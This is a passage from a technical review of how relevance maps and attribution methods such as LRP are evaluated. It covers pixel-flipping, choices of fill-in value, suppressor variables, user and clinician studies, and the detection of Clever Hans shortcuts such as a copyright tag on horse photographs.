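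Their second argument is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are given random weights, because much of the network's behaviour stays intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that random weights let a group of weak activations contribute more than a group of strong ones. If the groups are equal in size and the strong activations are ten times as large, the chance is at most about 3%. When they randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a classifier with skip connections, the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with the original ones.

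The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses tasks in which each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passes the test as well as the plain gradient does.

Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. This restriction is fair, but it does not answer the other objections to the z-plus rule in deep networks. Testing the rule by explaining another class involves no random weights, and the proof about matrix products does not depend on any measure of similarity. For a user, the most informative version of the class test is probably to take a picture with two different objects, explain both classes and compare the signed scores.

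### Removing features in order of relevance

A map can pass these tests and still rank the inputs badly. Pixel-flipping checks the ranking by removing the most relevant features first and recording how fast the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed the version for colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They summarise the fall as the area over the curve,

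AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x) − f(x after k removals))

where k runs from 0 to L, the number of removals, and the result is then averaged over many images. A larger area means that the map found the important features sooner.

The next table applies the measure to the example network, setting removed inputs to zero.

| Scores that set the order | Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
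|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or LRP with the z-plus rule | x1, x2, x3 | 7, 2, 0, 0 | 4.75 |
| Random scores | average of all orders | 7, 5, 2.67, 0 | 3.33 |
| Sensitivity analysis | x3, x1, x2 | 7, 7, 2, 0 | 3.00 |
| LRP with the w² rule | x2, x3, x1 | 7, 6, 6, 0 | 2.25 |

Sensitivity analysis does worse than a random order here because it starts with x3, which is already zero.

Samek and colleagues got a similar result with photographs. They replaced up to 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of the image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times for each of 5,040 images from three collections. LRP had the largest area in all three. Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, came second. On one collection, SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues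 suggest its derivatives were unreliable on unfamiliar images. They also acknowledge that a derivative describes a particular small change, not the loss of a whole region.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores. The 0, epsilon, gamma, z-plus, alpha-beta and box rules all rank the inputs of the example network as x1, x2, x3, so they all get the same test result, 4.75, although the score of x2 varies between 1 and 3. The test can also fail to detect that a map ignores the class. In a photograph of a single object, a map that marks the object does well on the test whichever class the user chooses to explain. This may be why guided backpropagation, like several LRP rules, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced relevant regions with blurred copies.

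### The value that fills the gap

The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the output falls both because the image has lost information and because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Pixel-flipping measures these two effects together.

The replacement value can reverse the ranking of two methods even in the example network. Suppose the average values of the three inputs are 2.5, 1 and −1, and the user replaces inputs with these averages instead of zeros. The area is then 1.75 for sensitivity analysis and 1.13 for gradient × input. Replacing x3 now lowers the output by 2, while replacing x1 lowers it by 1. This version of the test evaluates gradient × input against a baseline other than zero, which the method implicitly uses.

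In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show how easily the ranking of methods changes on photographs. They filled the removed regions either with parts of another training image or with a plausible continuation of the picture generated by a diffusion model. They also varied whether the most or the least relevant regions were removed first. When the least relevant regions are removed first, the output stays high for as long as possible if the map is good.

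| Fill-in | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
| Another training image | Least relevant | LRP | Sensitivity analysis | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Sensitivity analysis | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |

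Across 40 combinations of fill-in, region size and network, Blücher and colleagues obtained 17 different rankings of methods when removing the most relevant regions first and 23 when removing the least relevant first. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a combination that ranks it first.

They recommend the symmetric relevance gain, which is the average output when the least relevant regions are removed first, minus the average output when the most relevant are removed first. Random scores get zero. You and your colleagues used the same kind of difference for BERT. The symmetric relevance gain reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. In the final comparison, LRP scored 0.35, sensitivity analysis 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient × input 0.05. Taking absolute values raised gradient × input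 to 0.19, which suggests that positive and negative scores within a region had cancelled out. Shapley values, which average the effect of a region over many combinations of the others, scored highest at 0.47 but need far more computation.

The symmetric measure does not remove the problem entirely. In the example network, with zeros as the fill-in, gradient × input scores 2.75 and sensitivity analysis −0.75, but with the average values they score −0.5 and 0.88. *Back to the Baseline* likewise reports that rankings still vary in a comparison of more attribution methods and more kinds of fill-in. None of the common fill-ins it examines both removes the information and keeps the image similar to those the network was trained on. Many networks even assign a class with high confidence to an image consisting only of the fill-in. The paper proposes generating, for each network, a replacement image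 that produces no activation in the layer before the output.

A method can also score well by finding adversarial changes, and realistic fill-ins help against this. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues filled removed pixels by inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the output, but the curve then levelled off. They attribute the early fall to small, unnatural changes that happen to disrupt the network's prediction, and did not observe this effect with LRP.

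Another approach is to train the network on damaged images, so that those used in the test resemble its training data. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this with images that lack one patch, and compares each patch's score with the drop in output when that patch is missing. Among 23 methods, integrated gradients could outperform methods based on Grad-CAM or on removing parts of the image, and the sign of the scores mattered more than researchers had assumed. However, the test applies to a specially trained network, which may not rely on the same features as the network the user wants to explain.

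Results for photographs may not carry over to other data. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) raise this concern about satellite and aerial images. They examine ten measures of explanation quality and five attribution methods, including LRP, on such images. For weather data, Higgs and colleagues object that physical laws link the inputs, so removing one alone creates an impossible atmosphere. They suggest perturbing related variables together.

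### Comparing scores with a known answer

Some researchers construct tasks for which they know the right explanation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a collection of artificial bird images in which a user can delete a whole body part without leaving a hole. The change in the network's output then shows how much that part mattered.

CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and co-workers published in 2022, consists of questions about computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes. Researchers know which objects each question concerns, so they can measure how much relevance falls on those objects. Arras and co-workers used the benchmark to argue that deep Taylor explanations do not have the problems that Sixt and colleagues had reported. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the study and dispute this claim. They think the exercise mainly shows how hard it is to evaluate explanations by experiment.

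A network may rely on evidence outside the object it is asked about, which is also a problem for the object boxes of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Even a map that marks the right object is weak evidence that the map reflects the model if it would mark that object for any question. With artificial scenes, users can check this by asking about two different objects in the same picture and seeing whether the relevance moves.

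Higgs and colleagues derive their known answers from physics. They trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection and have chaotic solutions. The network takes the current values of x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later, with an R² of 0.9999 (1 would mean perfect predictions).

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate derivatives that show how each future value really depends on each present one. They built three references from these derivatives. The reference for sensitivity analysis is the derivatives themselves. The reference for gradient × input and LRP is the derivatives multiplied by the present values. The reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values is the derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline, then multiplied by the distance from that baseline.

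The first test compared the methods with each other at 500 points. The LRP variants used the epsilon rule in every layer, except that two used the gamma or z-plus rule in the second-to-last layer.

| Methods compared | Correlation of signed scores | Correlation of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis with gradient × input and LRP | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |
| Gradient × input with LRP, epsilon or gamma rule | 0.95 | 0.90 |
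| Gradient × input with LRP, z-plus rule in one layer | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Sensitivity analysis and gradient × input are practically unrelated here, although both start from the same derivatives. Using the z-plus rule in only one layer made that LRP variant clearly different from the others.

Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Apart from the z-plus variant, the absolute scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with one built for another family. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is best overall. A user who judged gradient × input against the true derivatives would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

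The agreement was often worst where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Paths in the Lorenz system circle in one of two lobes and occasionally cross to the other. Within a lobe, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs. Between the lobes, errors grow quickly in certain directions. Forecasts are less accurate there, but the network can succeed only if it has learned those directions.

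Higgs and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the system stretches a small change. As the ratio rose, the error between the scores and their references fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while the forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23).

These comparisons test the network and the attribution method together. A mismatch in the sensitivity scores comes from the network, as in the fluid experiment of Chen and colleagues, but a mismatch in the LRP scores may come from the network, the propagation rule or both. A comparison with physics therefore can't replace tests such as pixel-flipping, which use the network's own responses. The system has only three variables and known equations, which makes it much easier to check than a real weather model.

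### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

The last test is to change the input slightly, keep only the copies for which the output stays nearly the same, and compare their maps with the original. If the maps differ greatly, the user should not rely much on the details of any one of them. An unstable map can still be faithful. Higgs and colleagues note that near a tipping point, small changes in the atmosphere have large effects, and a correct explanation should vary there too. Stability is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, since an edge detector produces stable maps without explaining any network.

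Tests with random noise may miss the effect of deliberately chosen changes. Dombrowski and co-workers showed in 2019 that barely visible changes to an image can give it an almost arbitrary relevance map while the network's output stays nearly the same. Anyone who controls the input can therefore influence the explanation.

The owner of a model can also manipulate its maps by changing the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) exploits the fact that realistic inputs occupy only a small part of all possible inputs. Elsewhere, the owner can alter the function freely without changing any prediction that matters. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data, and compare these two models:

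f = x1 + x2

g = 5·x1 − 3·x2

The functions f and g give the same output for every realistic input. At (1, 1), both outputs are 2, but gradient × input gives the two input features scores of 1 and 1 for f, and 5 and −3 for g.

The paper's remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the realistic inputs, which in this example lie along the direction (1, 1). Projecting the gradients (1, 1) and (5, −3) onto that direction gives (1, 1) in both cases. For real images, the user first has to estimate these directions from data. The corrected maps also did well in pixel-flipping on small pictures of clothing.

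Removing features would not have exposed the manipulation. Setting x1 to zero lowers f by 1 and g by 5, matching the original scores. Each map is faithful to its own model, but the maps differ only because the models respond differently to inputs that never occur. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats real cases should test it with realistic changes, which here means changing both inputs together.

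## Reading a relevance map and why it takes expert knowledge

Even a relevance map that accurately reflects the network shows only where the relevant pixels are, so the reader has to work out what the network is responding to in them. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give two examples from a version of VGG-16 that detects objects in photographs. In one, the network correctly reports a train, and the LRP map highlights lines on the ground below it. In the other, the network reports a train where there is none, and the map highlights similar lines. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. Both maps fit this explanation, but they would also fit a network that responds to parallel edges, or to the colour or texture of the track bed.

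### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Colour, shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a single map cannot separate them. The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions a study that used LRP to show that an image network favoured colour over shape. Showing this requires more than one map, for example maps of the same object in different colours. The survey also reports the complaint that LRP leaves the user to interpret the model's reasoning, which led researchers to develop a concept-based version.

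Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map cannot highlight contrast or lighting, because these belong to the whole image, and may even draw attention away from them. Missing features are also hard to show. When the network overlooked an object, the maps usually marked very little, although a person could easily have pointed out, for example, that the cat's head was hidden. Some rules do give relevance to empty background, such as the black bars beside the "3", but the reader has to know what could have filled it.

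Maps also leave out how features work together. Compare two models with two inputs each:

f = x1 + x2

g = 2·x1·x2

At (1, 1), both models output 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input in both models a score of 1. But removing x1 lowers f to 1 and g to 0. If the inputs were two symptoms, each would count as evidence by itself in f, while only the combination would count in g. A doctor would want to know which of these the model had learned, but couldn't tell from the scores.

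### The same scores in different colours

Software converts the scores into colours to draw a relevance map. In the example network, the 0 rule gives scores of (6, 1, 0) and the z-plus rule gives (5, 2, 0). The table shows how bright each input would appear under two common ways of scaling these scores, where 1 is the brightest colour.

| Scaling | Brightness for (6, 1, 0) | Brightness for (5, 2, 0) |
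|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest score in the map | 1, 0.17, 0 | 1, 0.40, 0 |
| Cap scores at 2, then divide by 2 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

With the first scaling, x1 clearly dominates both maps. With the second, x1 and x2 look equally important in the z-plus map, although x1's score is 2.5 times x2's. Neither scaling shows that x1 scores higher under the 0 rule than under the z-plus rule. A fixed scale from 0 to 7 would show each input's share of the output, which is 0.86 and 0.14 under the 0 rule and 0.71 and 0.29 under the z-plus rule.

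Dividing by the highest score also hides the size of the output. Scores of (0.06, 0.01, 0), from an input the network barely responds to, would produce the same picture as (6, 1, 0). Maps for different classes are comparable only if they share a scale.

Even with a shared scale, people are poor at adding up colours. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) tested this with BagNet, a network that maps the evidence for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest sum. Participants saw the maps for four classes without the sums, which would have given them the answer, and had to identify the network's prediction by looking for the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded in 50.4% of cases when the prediction was correct and in 30.0% when it was wrong, while guessing would give 25%.

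A relevance map also needs a colour key. In the maps of Alqaraawi and colleagues, blue marks evidence against a class, but in many Grad-CAM images it only means low relevance. If the colours run from the lowest score to the highest, zero can have a different colour in each map. Centring the scale on zero keeps its colour the same.

Another decision is how to combine scores. Suppose the three colour channels of a pixel have relevances of 3, −2 and −1. They sum to 0, so the pixel disappears from the map, but their absolute values sum to 6, which could make it one of the brightest. Montavon and colleagues add up the signed scores, which preserves the total. They also suggest pooling scores over larger regions, such as an object and its surroundings, and showing the pooled scores in a chart if there are only a few regions. Pooling makes a map easier to read but can hide how the model works. When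 Higgs and colleagues combined the absolute scores for all three outputs of their Lorenz-63 network, the result no longer showed that one input mattered mainly for a single output.

### A sensor that measures only noise

A score can be correct and clearly displayed and still mislead a reader who does not know where the data come from. Suppose a sensor reads x1 = 4, which consists of a signal of 1 and noise of 3. A second sensor picks up the same noise but none of the signal, so x2 = 3. A model that computes

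f = x1 − x2

recovers the signal exactly, whatever the noise happens to be. Here its output is 1. Gradient × input and the 0 rule both give scores of 4 and −3, and the leave-one-out effects are the same.

The input x2 carries no information about the signal, and its average value is the same whether or not a signal is present. The model uses the second sensor to cancel the noise in the first. Someone who knows the instruments would see this, but a novice would probably read the −3 as evidence against a signal. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the quantity the model predicts but improves the prediction.

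The z-plus rule avoids this problem when the noise is positive, because it gives x1 the whole output of 1. If the noise is −3, the sensors read −2 and −3, the output is still 1, and the contributions are −2 and 3. Because the z-plus rule keeps only positive contributions, it then assigns the entire output to the sensor that cannot detect the signal.

Haufe and co-workers showed in 2014 that even the weights of a linear model can mislead in this way. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend the argument to many attribution methods. They propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. In their model problem, x1 contains the signal plus noise of standard deviation s1, x2 contains only noise of standard deviation s2, and the correlation between the two noises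 is c. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x1 is three times as strong as in x2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, so looking only at the top-ranked features would not exclude the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues calculated that gradients, integrated gradients and several other methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. Pixel-flipping does too, because removing x2 makes the classifier worse. Faithfulness tests therefore cannot detect this misreading. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods performed poorly on such data.

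The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, the activation pattern of Haufe and co-workers, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, which does not vary with x2, so the covariance is zero.

A Taylor decomposition can give the same answer with a suitable root point. Without the signal, both sensors would read 3, and f(3, 3) = 0, so (3, 3) is a valid root. The scores are then

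R_1 = 1 · (4 − 3) = 1

R_2 = −1 · (3 − 3) = 0

Wilming and colleagues credit Kindermans and co-workers with the idea of estimating the noise from data and using it as the root. Finding this root requires knowing or estimating what the instruments would have recorded without a signal.

The original scores of 4 and −3 are still valid, since disconnecting the second sensor would raise the output from 1 to 4, as its score predicts. An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs those scores, while a scientist looking for signs of the signal in the data needs the scores of 1 and 0. Wilming and colleagues' definition suits the scientist's purpose. They acknowledge that they studied only a linear model and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target.

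### Knowing the method and knowing the subject

Explaining the −3 required expertise in both the method and the subject. The reader had to know from the method that a negative score describes the model's arithmetic and is not necessarily evidence against anything in the world, and from the subject that the second sensor cannot detect the signal.

In a brain recording, the second sensor could be an electrode near the eyes. Blinks and eye movements produce voltages that also reach electrodes elsewhere on the head, and a model can learn to subtract them. If a map marks the forehead, a novice might conclude that activity in the front of the brain determined the output. A specialist would suspect eye movements and check whether the voltage at that electrode varies with the target.

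Weather maps raise similar problems because forecasters often give a network anomalies, the differences between today's values and the usual ones. Higgs and colleagues note that the implicit zero baseline of gradient × input then corresponds to the average climate, so a region with ordinary weather gets almost no relevance. Someone who knows the method but not how the forecasters prepared the data would miss this.

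Correlated inputs make relevance maps of weather data harder to interpret, because one variable can stand in for another. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of air pollution in which a small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the LRP relevance. A network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as before. The subset was therefore sufficient for prediction, but the pollution may still depend physically on variables that the researchers discarded. Judging whether it does takes knowledge of atmospheric chemistry.

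Readers also need features they recognise. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The FIX Benchmark* that scores are only as interpretable as the features they belong to. A network receives pixels, but surgeons think in terms of organs, and cosmologists in terms of clusters of matter and the voids between them. In text, the relevant groups of words can also depend on the reader's expertise. Politeness in Japanese often involves acknowledging another person's place, whereas in Spanish-speaking countries it is more about mutual respect, so a map of a polite message needs different categories in each language.

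FIX measures how well automatic methods group pixels, words or moments in time into features that experts use. It contains six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. For medical images, it compares each group g with the best-matching anatomical region g*:

alignment = size of overlap between g and g* / size of their union

If a group of 6 pixels shares 4 with an organ of 8 pixels, the alignment is 4/10 = 0.4. Each pixel receives the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group contains it. The final score is the average of these values over all pixels.

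Existing grouping methods scored poorly on alignment. On chest X-rays, the best reached only 0.34. On images of gallbladder surgery, a large segmentation model scored 0.36, while treating the entire image as one group scored 0.46. The score for the entire image is the fraction of it that the largest labelled region covers. On maps of matter in the universe, random groups did about as well as almost every other method. A user who wants relevance per organ or per void will therefore usually need an expert to mark these regions before pooling the scores.

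### When a map agrees with the expert

Experts tend to judge a relevance map by whether it marks what they would have looked at. Researchers call this agreement plausibility, and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects the way the model made its decision. Higgs and colleagues warn that a map can match a scientist's understanding without being faithful.

An implausible map is equally ambiguous on its own. The network may rely on an artefact, the attribution method may have failed, or the network may have learned a real pattern that the expert does not know. Wilming and colleagues imagine a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a map of a tissue sample and ignores unfamiliar ones. If the developers then prefer methods whose maps please pathologists, each group may reinforce the other's mistaken beliefs.

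Some medical studies treat plausible maps as a sign of reliable predictions. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour or was mostly blue. They had seen these differences between correct and incorrect cases in their own data. But a prediction can still be wrong when the heatmap focuses on the right area.

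Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that this rule does not generalise. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two network architectures and three attribution methods at three sites, and concluded that overlap between a map and the area radiologists marked should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. It also found a reversal between sites that a single-hospital study could not have revealed. In related work it cites, the relevance inside the lungs stayed largely stable at a new hospital while the network's confidence became less accurate.

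*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) checks separately whether a mammography map locates the cancer, whether it marks the pixels the classifier uses, and whether the classifier relies on the cancer. Separate checks are necessary because a map that misses the cancer may still accurately show which pixels a bad classifier uses.

Written explanations can also be plausible without being faithful. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a language model's explanation of its own answer matches expert reasoning. For example, two models might both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If one mentions that the patient is 37 and looks distressed, and the other mentions a fever and a fast heart rate, clinicians would consider only the second explanation relevant.

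T-FIX uses a language model to split an explanation into single claims and compare them with a list of expert criteria. A claim scores 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match, and 0 if it is irrelevant or has no basis in the input. An explanation with two full matches, one partial match and one invented symptom would score 2.5/4 = 0.63. Six models available in January 2026 averaged between 0.54 and 0.92 on cosmology and psychology tasks, depending on the task and the prompt, and between 0.22 and 0.77 on medical tasks. These scores had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of the models' answers.

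Even a perfect T-FIX score would show only that an explanation contains what experts look for. A model could list the right symptoms but base its answer on something else. A language model drafted the criteria from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. The experts may have agreed with nearly all of them, or they may have accepted criteria they wouldn't have written themselves.

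### Experiments with non-experts

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies often disagree on whether explanations improve trust, understanding or performance. One reason is that many of these studies measure opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated how strongly they agreed that each gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision and made them trust it. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), 75% of participants found written summaries of concept-based explanations helpful. Readers who are satisfied with an explanation may still have misunderstood the model.

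Alqaraawi and colleagues instead asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the animal in each of 14 photographs of cats or horses. For each photograph, participants could study the network's results on 12 similar images. Six of these were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the 12 images, made with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). Independently of this, half saw the network's class scores.

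Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither kind of information made participants more confident. Across all groups, participants were right 79.4% of the time when the network had recognised the animal, but less than half the time when it had made a mistake. They expected the network to succeed in 67.3% of cases, but it succeeded in 42.9%.

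The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of those listed by people with maps and 54.6% of those listed by people without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. This focus helps if the network relies on legs, but it could distract people from a problem with lighting.

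Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering four kinds of explanation. They used bird species and hid the names to stop participants from relying on their own knowledge. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM maps.

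| Task | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Picked the correct species out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the network's choice out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% |

The maps made wrong predictions almost as convincing as correct ones. When the network was wrong, participants identified the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing. They trusted a prediction about equally whether or not its map highlighted the bird, so a high score for locating objects does not show that a map is useful to people.

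The participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the task is far from a real use of such maps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This objection mainly concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It matters less for the tasks in the table, which have right and wrong answers.

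Poor explanations can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations during training, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of what catches the eye in an image, which contain no information about the classifier. The control group did worse than the people who saw no explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a text classifier even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

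Maps have helped most clearly when the fault was simple and visible. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ribeiro and co-workers, who deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. This task required hardly any expertise, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

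### Experiments with clinicians

Results are mixed even among clinicians, who have the subject knowledge that most participants in these experiments lacked. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the maps' effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or on concepts more often improved both opinions and decisions.

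A randomised experiment by Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, separates the effect of a relevance map from that of the prediction. They asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 people, each with one of five genetic syndromes or none, from facial photographs. The geneticists answered first without help and then after seeing a neural network's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw relevance maps and total scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The maps came from DeepLIFT, which passes relevance back through the layers much as LRP does. Sümer and colleagues chose the photographs so that the network misclassified a third of them.

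| Change after seeing the network's output | Prediction only | Prediction and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy, network correct | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, network correct | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, network wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The maps did not improve accuracy, and wrong predictions misled both groups about equally. But participants' confidence, measured on a five-point scale, rose more with maps when the network was right and fell more when it was wrong. This could be valuable in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order a genetic test. With so few participants, though, the differences may be due to chance.

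*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised three radiologists' accuracy on 912 lung scan images from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But each radiologist read the scans first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same scans twice. A control group that reread the scans without maps would have shown how much.

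The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, were far less impressed. They examined five maps, and none of the radiologists agreed that the maps were specific enough. Most complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place. Ud Din and colleagues classify any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include both this study and the one on lung scans.

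## From relevance maps to a tested claim about a model

A conclusion drawn from a relevance map is a hypothesis until someone changes the input or the model and measures the result. The best-known example of a map that led to such a test involves a classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP to discover this fault in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) then extended the analysis from single maps to whole datasets in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

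### The horses and the copyright tag

Bach and colleagues compared a version of CaffeNet with a Fisher vector classifier, which applies a linear model to statistics about many small patches of a photograph. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers had almost the same average precision for horses, 81.6% for CaffeNet and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with the object above those without it.

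CaffeNet's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The same corner stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the maps of many horse photographs, so the first photograph was not an exception. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and they came from a single online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

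### Summing relevance over regions

To measure how much a model relies on an object's surroundings, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that PASCAL VOC provides around each object. In the version of Lapuschkin and colleagues, which counts only pixels with positive relevance, the outside-inside ratio is

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the boxes) / (average relevance per pixel inside the boxes)

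μ divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, so it differs from the share of relevance outside the object. Suppose 2,000 pixels inside the box have a total relevance of 10, and 8,000 pixels outside have a total of 20. Two thirds of the relevance lies outside, but μ is 0.0025/0.005 = 0.5.

The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than CaffeNet. It gave relatively little relevance to the horses in horse photographs. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, because it relied on water and sky. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both models on an image of a shipwreck on land, CaffeNet still treated the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat, while the Fisher vector classifier predicted an aeroplane.

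The ratio is only a rough guide. The box around a climbing aeroplane also contains a lot of sky, and a small tag has little effect on an average over thousands of pixels. CaffeNet's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that the network used the borders of the pictures.

Pooled scores can also show how a model changes during training. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They divided the average relevance of each game object by the average for the whole screen. The ball and paddle gained relevance first, then relevance shifted to the tunnel at the side of the wall, which lets the ball get behind the bricks and score quickly. Sensitivity analysis did not show this shift. It gave high scores around the ball, where movement would most change the predicted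 reward, but none to the tunnel.

### Filtering relevance through chosen neurons

Filtering relevance through chosen neurons, as with h1 and h2 in the example network, can separate features that occupy the same pixels. Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al., 2023) filters relevance through the channels of a convolutional network. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

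*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how the user selects one or more channels in a layer and passes relevance down only through those. Suppose a network that detects smiles has a logit of 5, of which 1 unit passes through a channel for mouths and 4 through a channel for watermarks. Filtering by each channel separately gives two maps that add up to the ordinary map.

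The analyst still has to find out what a channel responds to, for example by looking at the images in which it receives the most relevance, so the label "watermark" is another hypothesis. The method also assumes that channels in deep layers correspond to concepts that people recognise, but some may respond to several unrelated things.

The horse classifier has no channels, but it computes separate statistics for eight overlapping areas of the picture. An analyst could keep only the relevance that passes through the statistics for the bottom of the picture, where the tag is.

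### Clustering many maps

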